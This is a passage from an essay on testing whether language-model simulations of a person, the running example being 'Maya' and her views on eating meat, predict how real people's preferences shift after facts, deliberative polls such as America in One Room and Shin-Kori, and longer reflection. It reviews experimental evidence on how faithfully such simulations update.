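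This older method is a kind of simulated adviser built from survey data, but it assumes that an informed Maya would think like informed people with similar recorded traits, such as age and education. Suppose that among people of her age and education, the well-informed rate their wish to give up meat at 4 on average and the uninformed rate it at 2. If 1.5 points of that difference exist because people who care about animals read more about farming, teaching Maya the facts would raise her rating by 0.5 points, while the method would predict a rise of 2.

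A language model could easily make the same mistake, because it has learned from text in which well-informed people tend to hold certain opinions. When a user asks what Maya would think if she knew all the facts, the model may just describe the opinions of knowledgeable people with her background. A randomized experiment can reveal this, because the model would predict larger changes in opinion than the experiment finds.

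Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, used ordinary surveys and randomized experiments to study the effect of knowing specific facts, such as whether the crime rate is rising or falling and how much of the American federal budget goes to foreign aid. Ignorance of these facts led many Americans to hold political views they would not otherwise have held. Gilens also found that measures of general knowledge don't adequately capture this effect. Someone can know how Congress works and still be wildly wrong about foreign aid, and raising that person's general knowledge score in a statistical model wouldn't correct the mistake.

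### When beliefs move more than preferences

A well-known set of experiments shows that people can learn a lot from information without changing what they want done. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) gave Americans interactive, personalized information about income inequality, the link between top tax rates and economic growth, and the estate tax (a tax on what people leave when they die). About 4,000 respondents took part in the first experiments and another 6,000 in follow-ups, according to the working-paper version.

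The information changed people's views about inequality a lot, but changed their preferences on most taxes and government transfers only slightly. But telling people how few people leave enough money to owe estate tax doubled support for that tax. Kuziemko and colleagues attribute this large effect to how badly misinformed people had been. They explain the small effects on other policies partly by low trust in government, since prompting people to think badly of the government substantially reduced support for transfer programmes. People also didn't always connect their concern about a social problem with the policies meant to address it.

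So a simulator has to predict both what a person will learn and how it will affect them. Maya might be appalled by what she reads about cages and decide that farmers should change their methods, but still want to eat her father's lamb as much as before. A simulator could correctly predict her shock and still wrongly predict that she would want the lamb less.

Deference to the experimenter, which Haaland and colleagues call an experimenter demand effect, is a problem here too. Giving the control group an unrelated text doesn't solve it, because only the treated group gets a hint of what the researchers want. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking the question again a few weeks later, in a survey that appears to be about something else.

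A later survey also shows whether the effect lasts, though a fading effect is hard to interpret. If Maya's rating rises to 3 and falls back to 1 within a month, she may have forgotten the facts, or she may have thought them over and decided that they don't matter much. The drop is some evidence about her ideal answer only if she thought the facts over, since an ideal adviser forgets nothing. Asking the factual questions again helps to separate the two explanations, because forgetting can't explain the drop if Maya still remembers the facts.

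### Averages and individual effects

Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures an average effect and never one person's. To see why, it helps to use the standard notation, which Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, also use. Let Yᵢ(1) be the rating that person i would give after reading the facts, and Yᵢ(0) the rating the same person would give without them. The effect on that person is

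τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Researchers see only one of Maya's two ratings, because she either reads the facts or doesn't. But they can estimate the average of Yᵢ(1) from the people who read the facts and the average of Yᵢ(0) from the people who didn't. The difference between these averages estimates the average of τᵢ.

Very different individual effects can produce the same average. If the facts raise the average rating by 0.5 points, everyone may have moved up by 0.5, or half of the people may have moved up by 3 and the other half down by 2, since (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. A person's rating might fall because she learns that the farms near her are better than she feared and feels more comfortable about eating meat. A forecast of +0.5 for Maya would be right in the first case and badly wrong in the second.

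Comparing the full distribution of ratings helps only sometimes. If half of each group answers 2 and the other half answers 8, the facts may have changed nobody's answer, or they may have moved everyone who would have said 2 to 8 and everyone who would have said 8 to 2.

Comparing Maya's ratings before and after she reads the facts doesn't fully solve the problem either, because part of the change might have happened anyway.

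A simulated Maya doesn't have this limitation, because researchers can run the same simulated person both with and without a piece of information and subtract one answer from the other. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) points this out and does it for simulated respondents to a survey about inflation. The model therefore gives an exact effect for each simulated person, but no experiment can check any of these individual effects.

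### Sorting people by their predicted shift

Researchers can still check such predictions in groups. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before anyone reads anything, the adviser predicts each person's rating with and without the facts. The difference is the person's predicted shift.
2. The researchers seal the predictions and sort people into groups by predicted shift.
3. Within each group, they randomly give half the people the facts and the other half an unrelated text.
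4. They subtract the average rating of the untreated people from that of the treated people, separately for each group.
5. They compare these measured effects with the predicted shifts.

Marketers use the same idea to decide which customers should get a discount. *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation* (2026) explains that comparing treated and untreated people within a selected group estimates the effect on that group only if the group was selected without using anything recorded after the treatment began. If the adviser saw comments that people wrote after reading the facts, it could put those who already sounded persuaded in the group with the largest predicted shifts. The treated people in that group would then differ from the untreated ones for reasons other than having read the facts.

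Here are invented results for the 1,200 people in Maya's experiment, with 400 in each group:

| Predicted shift | Average prediction | Rating without the facts | Rating with the facts | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Middle third | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Largest third | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Everyone | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The adviser identified people who respond more to the facts, but it exaggerated how much they respond. Suppose it predicted that the facts would move Maya from 1 to 3.5, which puts her in the third of people with the largest predicted changes. People in that group moved by 1 point on average, so a better forecast for her would be about 2. An adviser that predicted a change of 0.5 for everybody would get the overall average exactly right, but researchers couldn't use it to tell who responds more.

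Chance could produce some of these differences. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, each measured effect has a standard error of

2.5 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.25

The 0.9-point difference between the top and bottom groups has a standard error of about 0.35, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 0.3-point difference between the lower two groups could easily be due to chance.

Researchers can reduce this noise by adjusting for something that predicts people's ratings. Arbour and colleagues show that adjusting for a prediction whose correlation with the outcome is ρ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². If people's first ratings correlate with their second ratings at 0.8, adjusting for the first ratings reduces the standard error from 0.25 to 0.15. Adjusting for the predictions of digital twins like those Peng and colleagues tested, which had a correlation of about 0.2, would reduce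 it only to about 0.245. The adjustment is safe even if the predictions are useless, because the estimate then becomes the ordinary difference between the groups. Filling in each person's missing answer with their twin's answer is riskier, because it biases the result unless the twins are right on average.

The adviser should also do better than a simple method, such as sorting people by how wrong their factual answers were, since the estate tax result suggests that badly misinformed people have the most to learn. If this sorting produces the same pattern as the adviser's predictions, the long interviews have added nothing.

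Even a good result leaves some doubt about Maya herself. The largest third moved up by 1 point on average, but half of them may have moved up by 4 points and half down by 2. Smaller groups reduce this doubt but need more participants, and no experiment can randomize within a group of only Maya.

### How well language models predict average effects

In 2024, GPT-4 could already predict which experimental treatments would have larger effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had it simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training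 data.

A high correlation doesn't show that the model gets the size of the effects right, and Peng and colleagues note that language models have overestimated effect sizes in earlier research.

Newer models also forecast the size of effects fairly well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans for 36 studies, almost all of them randomized, and had them forecast the results. The models had no internet access, and the results came out after their training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, made 862 forecasts about 21 of the studies. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 0.13 points on Maya's scale if ratings there have a standard deviation of 2.5.

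| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |
| Average effect in the other studies | 0.0348 |
| No effect | 0.0400 |

Forecasting no effect is the equivalent of the persistence baseline. GPT-6 Astra has a skill of 1 − 0.0213/0.0400 = 0.47 relative to that baseline, and 0.39 relative to forecasting the average effect in the other studies. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the studies, which no forecaster could predict.

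The models also estimated their uncertainty well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it 75 to 83% of the time. A simulated adviser should give Maya a range like this along with its best guess. However, the study plans were unusually detailed, and experiments with less detailed plans may be harder to forecast.

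Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) report that simulated respondents also reproduced the effects found in a repeated randomized survey about inflation expectations, at a thousandth of the cost.

Vivalt asked for the effects directly, so the models could do well without simulating anybody in particular.

### Predicting who will change

Results on individuals are much weaker. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether models that match people's answers well also predict treatment effects well. They simulated 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 psychological interventions about climate change. They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small, older models.

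On a 100-point scale, the language models' simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, slightly more than the 23 to 24 points for two ordinary statistical models fitted to real answers. But the language models' estimates of the average treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the statistical models. Across countries, the error in simulated answers was only weakly correlated with the error in estimated treatment effects (0.10).

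Li and Ji also chose prompts by checking which ones produced answers closest to those of the untreated people, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. In all three models, the best match came from a prompt that included examples from similar respondents, but that prompt made the estimates of treatment effects worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of climate action, the error rose from 8 to 44 points. A prompt that had the models reason through a theory of how values lead to action improved the estimates in eight of nine combinations, though it didn't consistently match people's answers better.

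This is direct evidence against judging an adviser by how accurately it predicts present preferences. If Maya chose the adviser that best matched her current answers, she might get one that is worse at predicting how learning facts would change those answers. Newer models may behave differently, but someone would have to test that on real experiments.

The models also linked beliefs and behaviour too closely. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with climate action among the real participants, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations. A simulator with the same fault might correctly predict that Maya becomes more worried about animals, but wrongly predict that she stops buying meat.

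Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, studied how individuals' views changed. They asked 391 people in Britain what they thought of universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after showing them three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models then predicted each person's second answer from their first answer, the comments, and a demographic and personality profile.

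Five of the models had no clear overall bias, but the average error ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models changed their simulated answers more often than the real people did, but by smaller amounts. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing, and the profiles did not consistently help.

The comments mostly tested persuasion, and without an untreated group Pohl and colleagues couldn't separate the comments' effect from random changes of answer. Still, an average effect would hide the mistake of predicting that many people change their answers slightly when a few actually change theirs a lot.

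Other evidence also suggests that models are better at general patterns than at exceptions to them. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Maya's case depends on interactions, because the same facts might affect her differently from someone who has no family meals to lose. Peng and colleagues mention that detailed digital twins in an earlier project reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the real people.

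*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyses about 2,000 people who answered the same 49 questions twice. About 55% of the variation in their answers came from stable reactions of particular people to particular questions, so individuals were not too random to predict. Yet models did not capture these reactions well, even when given richer descriptions of the people. Changes in people's answers are probably even harder to predict than the answers themselves.

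Researchers can measure progress by how much real data a language model replaces. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) calculates how many real people a statistical method would have to learn from to predict as accurately as the model. In an American household survey, the number was about 20 for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership. The paper extends the measure to treatment effects that depend on personal traits. If a simulated adviser's forecasts were only as accurate as those of a statistical method trained on 20 participants, it would be better to run a small experiment.

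Training on past experiments may help. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) further trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training, the model's predicted spread of answers was 26% closer to the real one than before. This improvement is in predicting whole groups, so the sorted-groups test would still have to show whether such training helps identify the people who change.

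### Who chooses the facts

Passing the sorted-groups test would have shown that an adviser can predict how these facts affect people like these participants, but not that these were the right facts to give them.

An entirely accurate briefing can still push people in one direction. An animal charity might tell Maya about cages, slaughter and the abilities of pigs. A farmers' association might tell her about improvements in housing, the income of small farms and the nutrients in meat. In an invented example, the charity's facts raise people's ratings by 1.5 points, the farmers' facts lower them by 0.5, and both together raise them by 0.3. An adviser that predicted all three changes perfectly would be useful to a lobbyist, but Maya couldn't tell from its predictions which briefing is closest to what her ideal adviser would know.

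The combined briefing seems the fairest, and some experiments add group discussion after a balanced briefing. Someone still has to decide how much space each side gets and which facts are relevant. Most people would leave out the history of the fork, but the effect of meat on the climate is harder to exclude, even though Maya's question was about animals.

The combined effect in the example is also smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, 1 point, because a fact's effect on someone depends on what else they know. The cages may matter less to Maya once she learns that her father buys from a farm without them. Even 20 facts allow just over a million (2²⁰) possible briefings, and an experiment can test only a handful. Full information would include far more than 20 facts, and GPT-4's poor record on interactions suggests that a simulator is most likely to go wrong on combinations of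 facts.

A briefing can't convey some of what an ideal adviser would know. Railton's ideal adviser has vivid as well as complete knowledge, and a percentage on a screen is rarely vivid. Sobel's example of never having tried pineapple raises a similar problem. Maya's rating of lentil stew may hardly change when she reads that it can be delicious, but it might change after she eats one good bowl.

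## Deliberation experiments with groups

Other people can supply some of what a briefing leaves out. If Maya spent a weekend discussing meat with a pig farmer, a vegan nurse and a father of four on a tight budget, she would hear objections to her arguments and could ask questions that a leaflet doesn't answer. Political scientists have organised similar weekends on public policy for decades, recording participants' views before and after. Researchers can therefore build a simulated version of each participant, give it the same information and discussion, and check whether its views change as the participant's did.

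### How a deliberative poll works

The best-known format is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. It works like this:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the public and survey them before they see any material.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee with opposing views checks it for balance.
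3. Participants discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups. A moderator makes sure that they cover both sides and keeps quiet about his or her own views.
4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Everyone answers the first questionnaire again, in private. The groups don't vote or try to reach a shared verdict.
6. Ideally, a control group answers both questionnaires without any briefing or discussion.

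Most voters have little reason to study policy, since one vote among millions will hardly affect the result. In a group of a dozen people, each opinion counts for more and the information is readily available. Supporters of these experiments therefore present the participants' final answers as what the whole public would think if everyone had the chance to consider the issue properly. They need a random sample, because a meeting of volunteers would only show what volunteers think.

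The aim of these experiments is close to that of ideal adviser theories. According to *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022), many people believe that deliberation moves participants towards their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. A weekend of deliberation falls far short of those conditions, but it comes closer than a leaflet or an afternoon's reading.

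### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of this deliberative poll, called America in One Room. The participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), as did a control group of 844 voters who did not attend.

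On 26 of the proposals, Democrats and Republicans started out sharply opposed. After the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of these, while the control group changed very little. Some of the shifts were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership (a trade agreement) | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
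| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | Democrats | 66% | 88% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn child a savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Participants from each party also came to feel warmer towards the other party. Their ratings of it on a "feeling thermometer" rose by 13 or 14 points from about 20. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford News (2021) that people began to see one another as human beings and developed empathy.

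For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again. They combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a single score from most liberal to most conservative. Ten months after the weekend, participants' scores had moved much of the way back to where they started, and the remaining change seemed to disappear in comparisons with the control group.

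In October 2020, just before the presidential election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics, and were more likely to think their opinions were worth listening to.

A simulator of these people would have had to predict large changes in policy views, a partial return to earlier views within ten months, and a big difference in voting intentions after that. The persistence baseline, which predicts that nobody changes, would do badly on many of the September averages, so a simulator could do much better than it.

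### Giving the briefing to language models

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used America in One Room to test five language models. They wrote a short profile of each of the 526 participants from 13 facts such as party, age, income and state. The model answered a survey question as that person. In a separate session, it read a balanced briefing and answered the same question again. GPT-5.1 did this for all 526 people and 72 questions. The other four models did it for 20 questions, and three of those models covered only 100 people.

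Wali and Tayyab sort a model's changes into four kinds by comparing them with people's changes. A match goes in the same direction and is of similar size, an overshoot goes in the same direction but too far, a reversal goes in the opposite direction, and rigidity means hardly any change.

Wali and Tayyab's main result concerns five statements about "those people", which they take to mean the other party. Four are unfriendly, such as "They just don't know enough." The fifth, that the other side has good reasons, is friendlier. The second column below shows the average change they report, where a positive number is supposed to mean more hostility.

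| | Reported change | Friendly statement reversed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | −0.62 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | +0.53 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −1.31 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | – | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | – | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | – | Rigidity |

The third column corrects a problem with the second. Agreeing more with the friendly statement means less hostility, but the reported average counts it as more. People's agreement with that statement rose by 1.01 points, which cancelled about half of the drop in their agreement with the others:

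(−0.01 − 0.30 − 1.41 + 1.01 − 0.35) / 5 = −0.21

Changing +1.01 to −1.01 gives −0.62. Wali and Tayyab report that three models overshot the human change by 5 to 7 times. With this correction, Gemini overshot by only about 2 times, while GPT-5.1's reversal remains. They give figures for each statement only for people, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, but if the correction affects Claude and Llama as little as it affects Gemini, those two models also overshot by roughly 2 times.

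The models may also have answered a slightly different question from the people. In their follow-up, Fishkin and colleagues say two of these items are about people "who disagree with you strongly", who need not belong to the other party. When Wali and Tayyab named the opposing party in the prompt, GPT-5.1's change shrank to +0.24 and Gemini's to −0.34.

### Self-sycophancy

Sycophancy in language models usually means telling users what they want to hear. Wali and Tayyab propose that these failures come from "self-sycophancy", in which the model conforms to its own stereotype of the person it is imitating instead of predicting how the briefing would affect them. For example, GPT-5.1 might have learned that partisans dislike the other side, and express more of that dislike once the briefing raises politics.

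In the first of two further experiments, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with Wikipedia articles on topics such as pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1's reversal disappeared, which suggests that political content triggers it. But both GPT-5.1 and Gemini now became friendlier to political opponents, and their answers fell by 0.75 points, a bigger change than the weekend in Dallas produced in people. It would be very strange for these articles to affect a person that much. Part of the models' apparent response to the briefing may therefore be a response to any long text in the prompt.

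In the second experiment, Wali and Tayyab asked simulated Democrats and Republicans about their own party. GPT-5.1's answers fell by 1.09 points, meaning its simulated partisans became kinder to their own side and harsher to the other, as the stereotype predicts. Gemini's rose by 0.42. Wali and Tayyab call this a stereotype of favouring one's own party, but most of the statements are unfriendly, so a rise seems to mean more criticism of it. Self-sycophancy is therefore a reasonable explanation for GPT-5.1's results but a doubtful one for Gemini's. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that behaviour alone can't distinguish self-sycophancy from other associations the models learned in training.

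### A weekend compared with a briefing

The people in this comparison spent a weekend in moderated discussion and questioned competing experts, while the models only read a briefing. Wali and Tayyab mention this difference as a limitation, but it affects the main conclusion a good deal.

Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. If that also holds for these five statements, a realistic simulation of someone who only reads the briefing should hardly change its answers. DeepSeek, which Wali and Tayyab count as a failure because it was rigid, might then be the most accurate of the five models, and the models that overshot would look even worse.

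GPT-5.1's reversal is harder to judge. Fishkin and colleagues expected information alone to "backfire" among strong partisans by entrenching their views. Wali and Tayyab cite a study of 52 issues and 10,100 people that found essentially no backfire. America in One Room can't settle this because it had no group that only read the briefing.

Wali and Tayyab also tried adding discussion by including replies from other simulated participants in the prompt. GPT-5.1's change fell from +0.50 to +0.17, so the lack of discussion may explain part of its reversal. But the addition made Gemini less realistic, as its overshoot grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change (by the uncorrected average).

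The experiment gives good reason not to predict the effect of a deliberative weekend by pasting a briefing into a prompt. The models might still be able to predict that effect from a description of the weekend, but nobody asked them for such a forecast. Vivalt got fairly accurate forecasts by giving models the full plans of upcoming studies. Maya's adviser could likewise forecast her answer from a description of the course instead of role-playing her taking it.

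On the policy questions, GPT-5.1's average change was within 0.04 points of people's. But people's answers moved by two points or more in 48% of cases, compared with only 8% for GPT-5.1. Some of the human movement is surely random, but the similar averages hide how rarely the simulated people changed their minds by much.

### Discussions without listeners

A simulated discussion can look convincing even if the participants have no influence on one another. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models. The study placed simulated South Koreans in groups of six, with three on each side of a policy question such as whether to protect the environment through stronger penalties or voluntary efforts. In each of three rounds, every participant spoke once after reading everything said so far. A private survey after each round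 recorded each participant's side.

The discussions had many features of real deliberation. Participants increasingly responded to one another's points, gave almost twice as many distinct reasons by the end, and often changed sides.

Jang and colleagues then ran the same simulated people in a "sealed monologue", in which each still spoke three times but saw only its own earlier statements. They changed sides in 39 to 44% of cases, compared with 41 to 50% in the discussions, which suggests that listening to others did not cause most of the changes. In five of the six models, the final split differed from that in the discussions by an average of less than half a person per group of six.

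The others' arguments had some effect. Individual groups differed more between a discussion and a monologue than between two runs of the monologue, mainly on the question about penalties. But most of the movement occurred even without an audience or an opponent.

Jang and colleagues had two other language models rate the transcripts. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on justification, respect and responsiveness as groups with many changes. So if a simulated Maya talks thoughtfully with a simulated farmer and then gives up meat, we can't tell from the transcript whether the farmer's arguments made any difference.

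The other participants had far less effect than one line in the first-round prompt, which reminded each participant which side it had chosen. With that line included, the rate of changing sides fell from 48% to zero in GPT-6-sol, and from between 40 and 49% to between 1 and 15% in the other models. A forecast for Maya might therefore depend heavily on whether the prompt mentions that she sees nothing wrong with eating meat.

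### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

Jang and colleagues also compared simulations with a real deliberative poll. In 2017, the South Korean government stopped building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and a commission asked a citizen panel whether to resume. According to Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases, the panel received a 70-page sourcebook in which each side wrote its own chapter, and held its final session from 13 to 15 October. The 471 members voted to resume construction (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*).

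For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated people from the real first-round survey records, using age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated people answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then held three rounds of discussion. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue instead |
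|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

The models started at between 29 and 89%, and all six ended with a majority for halting construction. Yet when asked directly, all six correctly identified the real panel's recommendation, which was to resume construction. Giving the plant an invented name moved no model more than 2 points closer to the panel.

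Qwen's results show why it isn't enough to score the answer at one stage. A test of only the opinions held after reading the summaries would have rated Qwen the best of the six, because its simulated people were only 2.1 points from the panel. But their support had started far above the panel's and fallen by 27.6 points, while the panel's rose by 2.3.

Giving simulated people the right starting opinions doesn't make them respond to arguments as real people do. Jang and colleagues told each simulated person the real respondent's first answer, unless that respondent had been undecided. The final shares of opinion came closer to the panel's, but mostly because the simulated people kept to the side the prompt gave them.

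Opinion in the real poll also changed more than its shares suggest. Before receiving any information, 35.8% of the panel were undecided, compared with only 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% (0.57 × 64.2 and 0.592 × 96.7), and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. The head of the commission said that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views. A forecast of no change would have been nearly perfect for the share in the table but would have missed all these changes.

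The same forecast would have been completely wrong about another South Korean poll. Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform* reports that support for filling more seats in parliament by proportional representation rose from 27% to 70%.

As in the American comparison, the models went through a much more limited process than the people. They read summaries of about 340 Korean characters per side and had no experts, moderators or question sessions. The missing parts of the process could explain some of the gap in the last stage, but not why five of the six models differed significantly from the panel before anybody had read anything.

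### Whose argument is it?

Jang and colleagues also gave each simulated member of the Shin-Kori panel an argument against its current position and changed only the label that said where the argument came from. In GPT-6-sol, the share who switched sides was:

- 93% when the label said it was their own previous statement
- 75% with no label
- 34% when it came from an expert
- 18% when it came from another participant

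In all six models, 81 to 93% switched when the label presented the argument as their own. In every model, fewer switched when the same argument came from another participant than when it had no source.

Real people also like to be consistent, but they would probably object to a statement falsely attributed to them. The models seem to treat earlier text as a fact about the person they are playing. This is a serious risk for any adviser that simulates reflection by having an imagined Maya write down her thoughts step by step. If the first step happens to include an argument against meat, later steps may follow it because it appears under her name, regardless of what the real Maya would have thought of it.

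For good updating fidelity, a simulation has to change its answer when the real person would, by about as much and in response to the same things. A realistic discussion and a correct starting opinion are not evidence that it does. A better test would randomly assign real people to a briefing alone, a briefing with discussion, or neither, and simulate all three. It would add an irrelevant briefing and a sealed monologue as controls for the model. It would then compare each person's change with the change in their simulation. Jang and colleagues couldn't make that comparison because the commission never released individual answers from the later surveys.

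### Is real deliberation a good standard?

A simulator that passed such a test would predict what Maya would say after a deliberative weekend. This would help find her ideal answer only if the weekend improves her judgment. Critics have raised several doubts about using answers given after deliberation as the standard.

Group pressure is the most familiar distortion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, an effect called group polarization. Members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they adjust their views to compare well with the others. Luskin and colleagues list two more possible distortions, in which members' views become more alike or move towards those of men and of richer or better-educated people in the group.

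Fishkin and colleagues reply that deliberative polls remove the conditions for this. The briefing covers both sides, participants are assigned to groups at random, nobody has to vote in front of others, and the final questionnaire is confidential. More than 90% of participants in America in One Room strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. The two parties also moved closer together.

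That last point is weaker than it looks, because pressure to agree would also bring the parties together in mixed groups. The trade agreement is better evidence for the defenders. Democrats already supported it more than Republicans did, and both groups became more favourable. If people had only been trying to meet in the middle, Democrats would have become less favourable. Still, answering a questionnaire in private wouldn't stop Maya from wanting to agree with people she has come to like, and the organisers count that empathy among the benefits.

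The second doubt is that whoever chooses the briefing may bias the result. Defenders point out that advisory committees include opposing views, and that opinions in America in One Room moved left on four topics and right on the economy. This makes a simple political bias less likely. But a committee drawn from both sides of a dispute may leave out what neither side talks about. It is also harder to say who should sit on a committee about how Maya ought to live.

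A few days is also very short compared with unlimited reflection, and the changes in policy views after America in One Room largely faded within ten months. Fishkin and colleagues answer that this doesn't matter for a public consultation. A government wants to know what people think when they have just heard the competing arguments, before their memories fade and they return to their usual friends and news sources.

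This is a good reply for a government that needs a recommendation on Monday, but it helps less with Maya's ideal answer, which is supposed to hold up under further thought. As with a briefing, her rating could drop later through forgetting or through further thought. Training a simulator to predict answers at the end of the weekend would not teach it to tell these two causes apart.

### Individuals behind the averages

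Deliberative polls aim to describe a public, so their results are usually averages, which can hide how individuals changed. Suppose Maya, her father and a neighbour start with ratings of 2, 5 and 8. After a discussion, their ratings might be 3, 5 and 7, or 7, 3 and 5. The average and spread are the same in both cases, but in the first, Maya and the neighbour have each moved one point towards the middle, while in the second, Maya has gone from the lowest rating to the highest.

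Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, distinguishes the two. It takes every pair of people and checks whether the one who gave the higher rating before still does afterwards. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

In the first case, all three pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In the second, Maya moves ahead of the other two, so only one pair keeps its order and τ is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

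In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) calculated τ for two large online deliberative polls, one about the metaverse and one about generative AI. Both polls randomly assigned some people to a control group that only answered the surveys. The people who deliberated had a lower τ than the control group on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. Deliberation therefore reshuffled who held which opinion more than answering the survey twice did. The spread of opinions sometimes grew and sometimes shrank.

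Goyal and colleagues see this as a possible sign that people engage with the arguments instead of drifting towards the group's average. This partly answers the worry about conformity, though reshuffling doesn't show that people changed for good reasons. Researchers can also use τ as a simple check on a simulation. If the simulated group has the right average and spread but a τ near 1, the simulation fails to reproduce most of the changes in individuals.

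They also linked transcripts to opinions in a third event, with 617 participants in 116 groups. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal tended to move further towards it, especially when speakers gave good justifications. New arguments didn't show the same link. The link between voiced support and opinion change also held, more weakly, for people who hadn't spoken on the topic. This event had no control group and the link is only a correlation, but it suggests that a person's final answer depends partly on who else is in the group.

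Maya's answer after a weekend would then depend partly on luck. If organisers assign people to groups at random, researchers can estimate how much by comparing the final answers of similar people in different groups. If people like Maya end at 3 in some groups and 7 in others, a forecast made before anyone knows her group should give weight to both.

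## Later endorsement after real reflection

A test can also give Maya a year to think instead of a weekend. The adviser first forecasts that she will come to rate her wish to give up meat at 8. Maya then reflects in her own way, perhaps by reading, visiting a farm, arguing with her father and going without meat for a month. At the end of the year, researchers ask whether she now holds the predicted view, or at least approves of it.

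This test is attractive because Maya does most of the judging. Nobody has to choose her briefing or her discussion group, and a year is long enough for first impressions to wear off. If she ends up agreeing with the adviser, it may have predicted her view correctly, or it may have led her to that view.

### What Maya might endorse

Endorsement can mean at least three things:

- Maya agrees with the view. She now rates her wish to give up meat at 8.
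- She approves of the change in herself. She is glad to have become someone who answers 8.
- She approves of the process. She thinks that whatever changed her mind was a good way for it to change.

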